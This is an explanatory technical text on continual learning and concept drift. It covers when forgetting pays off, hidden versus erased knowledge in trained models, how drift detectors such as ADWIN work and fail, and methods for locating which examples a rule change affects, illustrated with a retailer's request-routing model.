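The choice between bits A and C illustrates a general argument. A learner with limited computing can retain only so much information, and in a changing world there is always new information that would help. Some of it will improve later answers more than some of the old information. If the learner can identify which, and if the aim is the best average performance over the long run, it should drop the less useful information to make room for the more useful.

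Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts electricity prices, which follow one pattern in summer and another in winter. A large model can learn both patterns permanently. A model too small to hold both does better to relearn each pattern when its season arrives, much as people relearn how to fill out their tax forms every year. Losing the summer pattern in winter is still harmful forgetting, because the pattern remains valid and the small model will need it again. Kumar and colleagues argue that the loss is worth accepting because the winter pattern is more useful in the meantime.

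Whether capacity is scarce depends on the system. Storage is cheap, and Kumar and colleagues think computation is usually the limiting resource. Adding parameters makes every prediction and update require more computation, and a larger external memory takes longer to search. A system that learns from a huge and varied stream for years does face this limit.

Limited capacity does not explain most of the forgetting seen in experiments. Large networks typically use only a fraction of their physical capacity to hold information from their data, and the networks in the early experiments on catastrophic forgetting also had room for both tasks. Kumar and colleagues (2024) themselves complain that extra capacity soon stops helping on existing continual-learning tests. They propose building simulated worlds in which it always helps, for example by halving the error every time capacity doubles. The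 retailer's model has plenty of room for a few routing rules, so it could have learned the new returns rule without losing the recall rule.

The argument also requires some ability to predict what will recur. Requests about ice cream rise every summer, and an official's term has a known end. Product recalls are much less regular. Even if each request independently had a 3 in 10,000 chance of being about a recall, there would be no recall requests among 10,000 about 5% of the time. In practice, one faulty heater can produce hundreds of requests at once after a long period with none, so a quiet month is even weaker evidence that the rule is no longer needed.

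Kumar and colleagues reply that forgetting something that recurs is acceptable if the learner can relearn it quickly. A competent programmer who has forgotten a language can pick it up again at the start of a year-long project. This works when the knowledge is needed for much longer than it takes to relearn. If a product recall brings 500 requests in three days and the correct labels arrive a week later, the model will relearn the rule too late to handle those requests correctly.

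The last premise is that long-run average performance is the right goal. Kumar and colleagues define it as

average reward = lim inf (as T → ∞) of E[(1/T) × Σ Rₜ],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, the sum covers the first T steps, and "lim inf" picks the lowest value that the average keeps returning to. Any finite stretch of bad results vanishes from this average. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a learner which performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps can get the same average as one that does not. They suggest adding a second criterion where this matters, though they suspect that continual learning will often not need one. A single disaster would likewise have no effect on the average.

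Rare events that keep recurring do affect it, in proportion to their cost, but only if the reward includes that cost. Accuracy treats every mistake alike. Take the retailer's usual 10,000 requests and count a misrouted return or delivery as one unit of harm and a misrouted recall as w units. After the policy change, the old model makes 3,175 mistakes on returns and deliveries and 25 on recalls. The retrained model makes 475 and 300. Their total harm is therefore

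old model: 3,175 + 25w

retrained model: 475 + 300w.

Although the retrained model is far more accurate overall, it does more harm than the old model when w, the harm of misrouting a recall relative to that of misrouting a return, exceeds 2,700/275, or about 9.8. In that case, the retailer would have done better not to retrain.

Even with the right costs, an average doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare catastrophe with the same mean, so a firm that one catastrophe could ruin should not rely on the average alone. The case for forgetting is therefore strong for information with no foreseeable use, but much weaker for a small rule like the one for recalls, which takes up almost no capacity and may be very expensive to lose.

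### Erased and hidden knowledge

When a model stops giving a correct answer, it may have erased the knowledge behind the answer or only lost access to it. Kumar and colleagues similarly divide prediction error into *informational error*, which arises because the learner's state lacks useful information, and *inferential error*, which arises because the learner makes poor use of information it has. Their forgetting term covers only informational error. Backward transfer includes both, since a wrong answer lowers the score whatever its cause.

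In 2025, Zheng and colleagues coined the term *spurious forgetting* for cases where a language model seems to lose knowledge that a little training on old examples can restore. Palit, Draye and colleagues found in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026) that old facts can return even without old examples.

They trained a small language model on the biographies of 4,000 invented people, with six facts about each, such as a birthplace and an employer. They split the possible answers at random into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the other. Once the model could recall every fact, they trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

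Recall of the facts about group A collapsed to 12%. It partly recovered as training on the new people continued, although the model never saw group A again, and then slowly declined. At the low point, the researchers also ranked the correct answer for each fact against only the other answers in group A's half. The correct answer came first for 86% of the facts, compared with less than 2% for random guessing. The model could still tell the people in group A apart, but it was giving answers from the wrong half.

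Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift shared by all the old facts. Early in training, the quickest way to reduce errors on the new people was to favor group B's half of the answers for everyone. When they subtracted this shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Their analysis of a simpler model suggests why training later undoes the shift. The network keeps its internal signals at a fixed overall size, so a large common shift leaves less room for the details that distinguish one person from another. Once the model has learned those details for the new people, the shift interferes with them. But training does not reverse the changes specific to each old fact, which keep accumulating.

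A second experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Before further training, it recalled 87% of 422 real facts. Palit and colleagues then trained it on facts about invented people and, in a separate run, on real products whose manufacturers it could not name. At two points in training, they took the total change in each weight matrix (a block of the model's parameters) and removed its largest component. They tested the edited model, then restored the unedited weights.

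| New training data | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Recall of the old facts about invented people began to recover during training, but recall of those about real products kept falling, probably because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the common shift remained useful. In both runs, the edit restored many old facts but reduced recall of new ones.

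Filus and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in image classifiers. They used three sequences of tasks, one from CIFAR-10 and two from the larger Tiny ImageNet. The longest sequence had ten tasks of 20 classes each. After each task they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the classifier's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They call these features concepts. A concept might respond to furry animals or red objects.

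After the classifier was trained on later tasks, many earlier concepts no longer became active when it saw the old images. The researchers fitted a linear map from the classifier's new internal activity back to its old activity, and many of these concepts reappeared. For the rest, they trained a second, simple classifier to predict from the new activity whether each concept would originally have been active. This second classifier had at least some success with every concept, so by their criterion none was completely lost. The criterion is extremely lenient, because a concept counts as lost only if its F1 score (which combines a detector's precision with the share of cases it finds) is exactly zero.

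The methods ranked differently on hidden knowledge than on test scores. In the CIFAR-10 runs, elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, lost 26.26 points on the first task. Dark Experience Replay++, which replays stored examples along with the network's earlier outputs, lost 7.84. Yet inactive concepts were easier to detect in the network trained with elastic weight consolidation. Recovery was incomplete under every method except Learning without Forgetting, and it became harder under ordinary training and Dark Experience Replay++ as the network learned more tasks.

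How much a recovery proves depends on where the recovered information could have come from. The experiment on invented biographies is convincing because subtracting the same shift from every fact about birthplaces adds no information about which person was born in Boston, so that information must have survived in the model. Filus and colleagues fitted their map on the old training images, which could have supplied some of what they recovered. The edit to OLMo 2 required a saved copy of the old weights, so it might only have undone part of the training. Palit and colleagues checked for this and found that removing a random component of the same size restored nothing. In the run with real products, when both versions recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model recalled 73%.

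Showing in a laboratory that a recall rule survives somewhere in the model's parameters does not help the people using the system, such as a customer with a dangerous heater. But hidden knowledge is easier to restore than erased knowledge, at least for a while. In the simpler model that Palit and colleagues analyzed, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised recall of the others at its lowest point from 17% to 50%. By the end of training, the same replay had raised recall only from 54% to 62%, because it did little to stop the slow loss of individual facts. Failing to recover a fact does not prove that it was erased, since a better method might succeed.

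The old facts in these experiments all remained true, because the new training concerned other people, products or images. An obsolete answer might survive hidden in the same way, and later training on something unrelated could then bring back the old returns rule, much as it brought back the facts about group A. The retailer would then need to keep testing for the store-team answer after the model has stopped giving it.

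## What drift detectors can and cannot show

A drift detector compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Some detectors compare a model's error rates, which requires correct labels, and others compare only the inputs. The retailer would want an alarm when the returns policy changes, and another if retraining damages the recall rule.

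### Watching the error rate

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", is one of the most popular detectors. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007 in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*. With a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Record 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one, and add the result to a window of recent results.
2. Split the window into an older part and a newer part, trying every possible place for the split.
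3. For each split, compare the means of the two parts, which are their error rates.
4. If the means differ by more than a threshold for any split, drop results from the old end of the window until no split exceeds its threshold.

Dropping results counts as an alarm. The window grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length in advance. If the two parts contain n₀ and n₁ results, and n is their total, then

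threshold = √[(1 / 2m) × ln(4n / δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Bifet and Gavaldà prove that if the true error rate is constant throughout the window, the chance of a false alarm at any given step is at most the confidence parameter δ. Averages over longer parts of the window vary less, so the threshold is lower for them. The logarithm contains n because testing more splits makes a large gap more likely to occur by chance.

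For two halves of 500 results and δ = 0.05, m is 250 and the threshold is

√[(1 / 500) × ln(80,000)] ≈ 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

The new returns policy cut the retailer's accuracy from 95% to 68%. ADWIN would easily detect this 27-point drop. With 500 old results in the window, it would need about 87 new ones to do so if errors arrived at exactly the expected rate.

The damage to recalls lowered overall accuracy by only 2.75 points, from 95% to 92.25%. With 500 results in each half of the window, there are about 25 errors in the first half and about 39 in the second, and ADWIN raises no alarm. It would need nearly 20,000 results in each half to detect the drop. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the results, which helps when errors are rare. At 500 results per half, this threshold is about 10 points, so ADWIN would still miss the damage.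 It would need about 5,300 results in each half to detect it.

If the engineers ran ADWIN on recall requests alone, the loss would be 55 points, and 28 results in each half would be enough to detect it even with the simpler threshold. But they would have to think of monitoring recalls separately, and it is harder to find the affected requests without knowing in advance which kind to check.

Other error-rate detectors use different statistics. CUSUM adds up deviations from the expected error rate and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. DDM tracks the lowest error rate so far and raises an alarm when the current rate is roughly three standard deviations higher. EDDM measures the number of examples between consecutive errors. According to Khan and Sadaoui, EDDM detects moderately slow changes better than DDM but is more sensitive to noise.

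### What a change in the error rate means

A rise in a model's error can mean that its answers are obsolete and that retraining would help, but this inference is not always sound. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) prove that a rise in the old model's error coincides with a benefit from retraining if two conditions hold. The lowest error achievable by any available model must stay constant, and the training method must approach that error as it gets more data. If the lowest achievable error changes, a detector that tracks the model's error can signal drift when retraining would not help, or miss drift when it would.

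Suppose each request can go to one of two teams, and annotators who used to mislabel 5% of requests at random begin to mislabel 15%. A model that routes every request correctly now appears to make three times as many errors. The detector raises an alarm, although no rule is obsolete and retraining cannot help.

Now suppose that mislabeling falls from 15% to 5% just as the correct team changes for one request in nine. The old model's measured error rate was 15%. It is now

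8/9 × 5% + 1/9 × 95% = 15%.

An error-rate detector has nothing to notice, even though a ninth of the model's answers are obsolete.

Virtual drift can also raise the error rate. The retailer's retrained model correctly routes 95% of return and delivery requests but only 40% of recall requests. If recalls grow from 5% to 20% of the traffic, overall accuracy falls from 92.25% to 84%, even though the correct destination for each kind of request has not changed. The model needs more recall examples, and an engineer who responds to the alarm by discarding old data may delete the only ones available.

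Hinder and colleagues tested eight types of model on eleven datasets and found that virtual drift alone significantly reduced accuracy in all but two combinations of model and dataset. When they trained models on data from before and after the drift together, decision trees and nearest-neighbor models improved the most, while naive Bayes and two linear classifiers did not improve. A flexible model can learn a separate rule for each region of inputs, but a linear classifier has to fit one straight boundary to all of them, so even correct old examples can pull the boundary away from where it would best separate the new ones.

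A falling error rate is ambiguous too. A model that updates after every example usually improves as it sees more data, even if the distribution never changes. ADWIN's basic test treats rises and falls alike, so it can flag this improvement as drift. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) argues that only a rise in error should trigger an alarm, because only a rise calls for action. This avoids false alarms caused by learning, but it also misses changes that lower the error rate. For example, if the retailer abolishes an exception that the model never learned, the error rate falls and the detector does not report the rule change.

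### Comparing old and new inputs

Detectors that compare inputs do not need labels. The equivalence mentioned earlier, between drift and statistical dependence on time, helps to explain how many of them work. It comes from Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)*. Let T be the time at which an example arrives. The inputs have not drifted exactly when

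P(T in W and X in A) = P(T in W) × P(X in A)

for every period W and every set of inputs A. (The distribution may still differ at moments so brief that no data ever arrive in them.) With labeled data, the pair (X, Y) takes the place of X. Real drift means that the label still depends on time once the input is known.

The detector DAWIDD directly tests whether the data depend on time, using a whole block of data. It makes few assumptions about the form of the drift, but it usually needs more data than detectors that compare an old window with a new one. D3, one of these window-comparing detectors, trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance, the inputs must have changed. D3 normally uses a linear classifier, so it can miss differences that a straight boundary cannot separate.

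The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares old and new examples one numerical feature at a time. For each value of a feature, it finds the share of old examples and the share of new examples below that value, then measures the largest gap between the two shares. Because it tests each feature separately, it can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose that half of all requests mention a heater and half mention a refund, independently of each other. Later, half of requests mention both and the other half mention neither. The share mentioning each word is still 50%, so the test detects no change, although requests that mention both have doubled from 25% to 50% of the traffic.

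Even a correct alarm about inputs may be unimportant. If the retailer's new app adds "sent from the app" to every message, D3 could separate old messages from new ones almost perfectly. The inputs have drifted, but the correct routes are the same, and the phrase may not affect the model's predictions. Large samples make this problem worse because even tiny differences become statistically significant. Repeated testing also adds false alarms, about five in every 100 tests on data without drift at the 5% significance level.

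The comparison also depends on where the detector divides old data from new. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates this with a number whose average rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If the detector splits this period in half, the averages of the two halves differ by only 5. A split near one end represents that end accurately but averages together everything else. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that an alarm shows only that the chosen parts of the data look different.

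The 2023 survey by Hinder and colleagues reports a more optimistic result, that the chance of picking a split that hides drift completely is essentially zero. Both points can be right, because with enough data a detector will probably detect a change wherever it splits the window, but the split still affects the change's apparent size and timing.

### Why unlabeled data cannot reveal a changed rule

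If the returns policy changes but customers keep writing exactly the same kinds of messages, no detector can discover the change from the messages alone. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*. They study image recognition, but their proof applies to any kind of input.

The proof compares a world H₀, where the old rule holds, with a world H₁, where the new rule holds. Its premise is that P(X) is identical in both worlds, although P(Y | X) differs for some inputs, and that the detector sees only unlabeled inputs X₁, …, Xₙ drawn independently from P(X). The argument then takes three steps:

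1. The probability of any sample of inputs depends only on P(X), so it is the same in H₀ and H₁.
2. The detector bases its verdict on that sample. If it announces a new rule with probability a in one world, it does so with probability a in the other.
3. If the two worlds are equally likely to begin with, the detector is wrong with probability ½ × a + ½ × (1 − a) = ½.

The detector does no better than chance, and neither more inputs nor a more sophisticated test would improve it. Monitoring a fixed model's predictions or confidence scores doesn't help either, because the model computes them from the same inputs.

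In practice, a change of rule may also affect the inputs. For example, customers might start asking for the warehouse's address once the new policy is public. A detector could then flag the new wording, but someone would still have to know that it points to a new rule. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) says that monitoring without labels assumes a shift in inputs or predictions indicates a possible loss of performance. The proof shows why such methods need an assumption of this kind.

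Lamaakal and colleagues avoid the impossibility by supplying two kinds of extra information, which they also use to update the model. A revised specification describes what changed, and a few newly labeled examples show where the change applies. For instance, a memo that damaged goods now go to the warehouse team may leave it unclear whether a message about a "slightly scratched" kettle describes damaged goods, but a label can settle the question.

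Labeling requests without a specification can be inefficient. If a rule has changed for 5% of requests, engineers need to label 59 random requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and one surprising label may be an annotator's mistake. They can use the memo to choose which requests to label first.

An experiment in *What Changed?* (2026) shows the same limitation. The researchers tuned each detector's sensitivity so that it raised no false alarms on streams without drift, then tested it on other streams. D3, which received only inputs, still raised no false alarms but missed every change in the labeling rule. Detectors that monitor errors have the opposite bias, because they implicitly treat every drift as real.

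### Slow change, false alarms and delay

Khan and Sadaoui's June 2026 evaluation covered 15 methods, including several *ensembles*, which combine many models. They ran each method with two basic classifiers, naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as examples arrive). They used two real streams, one of electricity prices and one of network traffic, and six synthetic streams. Each synthetic stream had 40,000 examples and three drifts. The drifts were abrupt in three of the synthetic streams and took 1,000 examples each in the other three.

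The score was AUC, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are some of the averages on synthetic streams with Hoeffding trees:

| Method | Type | AUC, abrupt drift | AUC, gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTDD | error-rate detector | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| EWMA | error-rate detector | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| EDDM | error-rate detector | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| ADWIN | error-rate detector | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Dynamic weighted majority | ensemble | 0.72 | 0.61 |
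| Adaptive random forest | ensemble | 0.94 | 0.94 |

FTDD, which applies Fisher's exact test to recent and past errors, had the highest score of any single detector on abrupt drift but lost its advantage on gradual drift. ADWIN had the same average score on abrupt and gradual drift, but it was close to chance on two of the three gradual streams. The adaptive random forest, which gives each of its trees a detector and replaces trees that fail, had by far the highest score on synthetic data. On the real network traffic, its AUC was only 0.63, compared with 0.77 for a single Hoeffding tree with ADWIN.

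These scores measure how well the classifier predicted after it had reacted to any alarms. A low score could mean that the detector missed the drift, detected it too late, or that the classifier retrained badly on its window of only 50 recent examples. Khan and Sadaoui report neither false alarms nor detection delays, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations.

Iovine and colleagues measured both on a synthetic stream with gradual drift. They paired three detectors with three classifiers, including a version of the Hoeffding tree that replaces outdated branches:

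| Classifier | Detector | Average examples between false alarms | Average delay in examples | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
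| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

With naive Bayes, ADWIN detected drift about five times sooner than CUSUM or DDM and missed less drift, but it raised false alarms far more often. The choice of classifier affected the results as much as the choice of detector. DDM went about 238,000 examples between false alarms with naive Bayes, but only about 1,400 with a Hoeffding tree. A team that chooses a detector from a published ranking may therefore get quite different results with its own model.

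Detection delays are misleading on their own because they cover only the drifts that the detector found. DDM had the shortest delay in the table, 358 examples, but it missed 80% of the drifts in that test.

Iovine and colleagues also ran a larger comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets. This time the detectors monitored the errors of a simple classifier that predicts from a fixed number of recent examples. The researchers tried nine settings of the classifier and left the detectors at their defaults. The detectors generally did worse on gradual drift, which produces no sudden jump in errors.

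Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 drift detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then inserted a change at a random point so they knew when the drift began. The changes included swapped labels and rearranged features, in abrupt and gradual versions. SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best overall. Tuning each detector on six datasets and testing it on the seventh gave significantly better results than using its default settings. Shuffling makes the scoring reliable, but it removes seasonal and other patterns over time that could cause false alarms in a deployed system.

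The two benchmarks count alarms differently. Suppose a gradual drift starts at example 10,000 and ends at 11,000, and a detector raises an alarm at 11,400. The permitted delay is 1,000 examples. Cerqueira and colleagues count the delay from the end of the drift, so the alarm is correct. Iovine and colleagues count from the drift's marked time. If the marked time is the start of the drift, the alarm comes 400 examples too late, so it counts as false and the drift counts as missed.

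Outside such experiments, engineers rarely know when drift really occurred, so they may judge a detector by whether accuracy improves after its alarms. Gower-Winter and colleagues show why such improvement is weak evidence that the detector found drift. When they added ADWIN to naive Bayes and restarted the model after each alarm, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.3% on a stream of electricity prices and from 56.6% to 71.4% on one of forest types. Repeating the last label scored higher on both, at 84.8% and 91.4%. Neighboring examples in these streams tend to have the same label, so a model that keeps restarting on recent data can do well even if the detector's alarms are unrelated to drift. Each restart also discards what the model had learned that was still correct.

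### Late and missing labels

Error-rate detectors cannot react before labels arrive. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 requests a week and learns the correct route for each one a week later. ADWIN still needs about 87 labeled requests from after the policy change, but by the time it has them, about 10,087 requests have arrived since the change. At 27 extra errors per 100 requests, the old model has misrouted about 2,700 more requests than it would have without the change.

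Cerqueira and colleagues consider performance monitoring impractical when labels arrive this slowly. The usual substitutes monitor inputs or predictions, but neither would reveal the new returns policy if customers' messages stayed the same. The retailer could instead pay someone to label 50 random requests a day as they arrive. ADWIN would then receive its 87 labels in under two days, after about 2,500 requests and 670 extra errors.

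Random labeling takes much longer to collect enough examples of rare requests. A daily sample of 50 contains only two or three recalls, so collecting 28 would take about 11 days even during normal recall traffic. Labels may also be missing more often for some types of request than for others. If staff confirm the route of a return within a day but confirm the route of a recall only after an investigation, the measured error rate will mostly reflect returns and can stay low while the model misroutes recalls.

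The engineers can check for damage caused by retraining without waiting for new traffic, by testing the retrained model on a stable set of old recall requests before they deploy it.

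## Finding which knowledge the change affects

To build that stable set, the engineers need to know which answers have stayed the same. A drift alarm shows roughly when the change happened, but not which requests it affects. If they knew that, they could discard only the affected old examples and keep the rest, as Hinder and colleagues note in their 2023 survey.

*Drift localization* is the search for those examples. Suppose the engineers pool requests from before and after the alarm, and let T be the window that a request came from. An input x counts as affected by drift, or *drifting*, if

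P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T).

A kind of input is drifting if knowing that an input is of that kind changes the odds on when it arrived. If the two time windows are the same size, a request of a stable kind is equally likely to have come from either. Messages that end in "sent from the app" are drifting if the app is new, because they come only from the later window.

### Methods of localization

The same message rarely arrives twice, so engineers cannot estimate P(T | X = x) by counting copies of it. They have to pool similar inputs, and the methods differ mainly in what counts as similar.

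The kdq-tree, one of the oldest methods, cuts the input space in half along one feature, then cuts each half along the next feature, and continues while the pieces hold enough examples. It then compares the numbers of old and new examples in each piece. The cuts fall at midpoints regardless of where the drift is, so one piece can contain both drifting and stable inputs.

LDD-DIS, which Liu, Song and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Regional concept drift detection and density synchronized drift adaptation*, compares neighborhoods. For each example, it finds the most similar examples in both windows and computes

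local drift degree = (neighbors from the same window / neighbors from the other window) − 1.

The value is 0 when an example's neighbors are split evenly between the two windows, and 2 when 30 come from its own window and 10 from the other. The method repeatedly reassigns examples to windows at random to estimate how large a value can arise by chance. It cannot identify which features matter, so a change in one feature can go undetected when many others stay the same.

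A trained model can learn which features matter. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, describe a method that trains a classifier to guess when an example arrived:

1. Use a detector to date the change, and mark each example "before" or "after".
2. Set one example aside and train the classifier on all the others.
3. Compare the classifier's probabilities for the missing example with the overall shares of "before" and "after". If they differ by more than a threshold, the example is drifting.
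4. Repeat for every example.

(The detector D3 trains a similar classifier, but only to decide whether anything has drifted.)

The 2023 survey compared these approaches on artificial points that filled a square, which then shifted diagonally. It scored them by ROC-AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random drifting point above a random stable one. The kdq-tree was only slightly better than chance in nearly every test, and LDD-DIS almost never reached 0.6. A random forest that guessed which window each point came from scored close to perfect when it had enough examples. Rotating the data sharply lowered its score, because each split in the forest uses a single feature.

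### Conformal prediction

A classifier that guesses dates can learn chance patterns in its training sample, so researchers have to check it on unseen examples. Older methods run a separate test on each group of similar examples. When a few hundred test examples are split among many groups, each group has too few to reveal a small change. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate tests with a single comparison against all the unseen examples.

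A conformal classifier returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Here the possible answers are "before" and "after", and if the classifier can rule one of them out, the example is drifting. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pool both windows and draw a random sample with replacement, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all.
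2. Train a classifier on the sample to score how strongly any example resembles each window.
3. Take an example that the draw missed. For one of the windows, compare its score with those of the other missed examples that really came from that window:
   p = (1 + number of those examples that score no higher) / (1 + number of those examples).
4. Do the same for the other window, and keep the smaller of the two p-values.
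5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every missed example, then start again with a new draw.
6. Take the median of each example's p-values over all the draws. The examples with the lowest medians are the most likely to be drifting.

Suppose 99 other missed examples came from the earlier window, and only one of them scores as low for "before" as the example in question. Then p = (1 + 1) / (1 + 99) = 0.02. Very few examples from the earlier window look so unlike the rest of it, so this one is probably of a kind that was rare or absent then. Each example is tested against both windows, so a threshold of 0.05 would flag up to about 10% of examples in a single draw even if the data had no drift.

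Hinder and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images, with 500 runs on each:

| Image set | What changed | Images (before + after) | Drifting images | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | one class replaced another | 60 + 60 | 10 | conformal, with a neural network |
| NINCO (photographs) | one class replaced another | 60 + 60 | 10 | conformal, with a neural network |
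| Fish-Head (photographs) | the direction a fish faced | 250 + 250 | 98 | conformal, with decision trees |

Fish-Head, a dataset the researchers built for this study, contains ten classes of photograph, and only the photographs of one fish, the tench, drift. The researchers needed a larger sample because no method did better than chance with fewer images. The larger sample also had a higher share of drifting images, 20% instead of 8%, and the subtle change was still hard to find.

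No classifier was best on every dataset. Conformal prediction with decision trees performed best on Fish-Head but comparatively poorly on Fashion-MNIST. On Fish-Head, an older method with decision trees beat conformal prediction with a neural network. The researchers could rank these combinations because they knew which images were drifting, but engineers trying to locate a real change don't have that information.

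The main comparison used 100 draws. With 5,000 draws, which took much more computation, the median ROC-AUC for conformal prediction with decision trees on Fish-Head settled at about 0.90. A method with that score could still, for example, find 78 of the 98 drifting images while also flagging 68 of the 402 stable ones. Deleting every flagged image would then remove almost as many stable images as drifting ones.

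In this test, deleting even the drifting images would have been a mistake for a model that names the animal in a photograph. The label for a tench doesn't depend on which way the fish faces, so all the old labels were still correct.

### Drifting inputs and obsolete answers

Localization on inputs finds kinds of input that have become more or less common. The *affected region*, by contrast, is the set of inputs whose correct answer has changed. The two can be completely different, as an example with equal "before" and "after" windows shows. It follows 100 requests of each of two types, and other requests make up the rest of each window:

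| Request type | Earlier window | Later window | Share from the later window | Old answer obsolete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivery questions | 20, all for the delivery team | 80, all for the delivery team | 80% | No |
| B: damaged goods | 50, all for the store team | 50, all for the warehouse team | 50% | Yes |

Type A requests are drifting, because 80% of them come from the later window, compared with 50% of all requests, but their correct answer has not changed. Type B requests are split evenly between the two windows, so a test on inputs alone detects no drift, even though every old answer for them is now wrong.

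Adding the label to the input lets localization catch type B, because the pair "damaged goods, warehouse team" appears only in the later window. But localization still flags type A, since 80% of the "delivery question, delivery team" pairs come from that window.

The 2020 review by Lu and colleagues describes drift regions as places where the old and new concepts conflict, but identifies them by differences in P(X, Y). In the review's example, the conflict and the difference occur in the same place. The boundary between two classes of points in a 10-by-10 square moves from x₁ + x₂ = 8 to x₁ + x₂ = 9. The strip in between, 8.5% of the square, changes class, and nothing else changes. For type A, however, P(X, Y) changes without any conflict.

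What separates the two types is whether the label gives any further information about the date once the input is known:

P(T | X = x, Y = y) ≠ P(T | X = x).

Of the type A requests, 80% come from the later window whatever their label, so the label adds no information about time. Of the type B requests, 50% come from the later window, but the share is 0% for those labeled store team and 100% for those labeled warehouse team. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (2020) includes a theorem confirming that this dependence between label and time marks real drift. Engineers therefore have to test whether labels depend on time among requests of the same kind to locate obsolete knowledge.

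The test needs several labels of each kind from both windows. Suppose three old requests about damaged goods all went to the store team and three new ones all go to the warehouse team. If the dates had nothing to do with the labels, a split this clean would still occur 10% of the time. With five requests from each window, it would occur 0.8% of the time. But engineers who test 200 kinds of request will see some clean splits by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, they would need about eight requests of each kind from each window.

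Monitoring errors in separate groups is an easier approximation. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation under Controlled Distribution Shift*, sort inputs into clusters and run the detector ADWIN on the model's errors in each one. This can reveal a problem in a small cluster even when the overall error rate barely changes, and nobody has to name the cluster in advance. On five datasets with artificial shifts, retraining only when a cluster triggered an alarm cut retraining effort by up to 75% while keeping accuracy competitive, although constant retraining on recent data often scored higher. A rise in a cluster's errors can still come from virtual drift, so the engineers would have to check the labels before declaring any rule obsolete.

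### Deleting only the examples that conflict

Some stream classifiers store labeled examples and give each new input the most common label among its nearest neighbors. Deleting an example removes what the system learned from it, so researchers have long worked on rules for choosing which examples to delete.

In *A Concept Drift-Tolerant Case-base Editing Technique*, Lu and colleagues review several methods for choosing which stored examples to stop using. Locally Weighted Forgetting lowers the weight of the stored examples closest to each new one and discards those whose weight falls too low, so it forgets only where new data arrive. IB3 tracks how well each stored example predicts its neighbors and permanently deletes the poor ones. PECS judges examples by their latest predictions and deactivates the poor ones, so an example can return if it becomes accurate again. IBL-DS responds to a drift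 alarm by deleting mostly older examples throughout the input space. Lu and colleagues warn that this can remove rare but correct examples.

Knowing the drift region allows a more selective rule for deleting old knowledge, but being in that region is not enough to justify deletion. When Lu and colleagues tested their localization method on artificial data, it correctly highlighted the area where labels had changed, but it also highlighted a corner where one class had only become more common.

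Dong, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *A Drift Region-Based Data Sample Filtering Method*, therefore require a conflict as well. After a drift, their method, CM-DRIFT, deletes an old example only if both of these conditions hold:

- The example lies in the drift region.
- At least one of its nearest neighbors comes from the new window and has a different label.

This rule would keep the old examples of type A, even if the method placed them in the drift region, because their new neighbors have the same label. It would remove those of type B. The method can find type B because it groups nearby examples that have the same label, so a changed label alters the counts even when the inputs do not change.

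One test of the method used artificial points in a square, like those in the review's example, with 10% of the labels switched at random. When the boundary moved from 7 to 8, the method found 98% of the points in the true drift region, but only 53% of the points it flagged belonged there. Most of the wrongly flagged points lay just outside the region. The share of flagged points that were correct was 83% when the boundary moved from 7 to 11. The second condition limits the damage from these mistakes, since a wrongly flagged example stays unless a new neighbor contradicts it.

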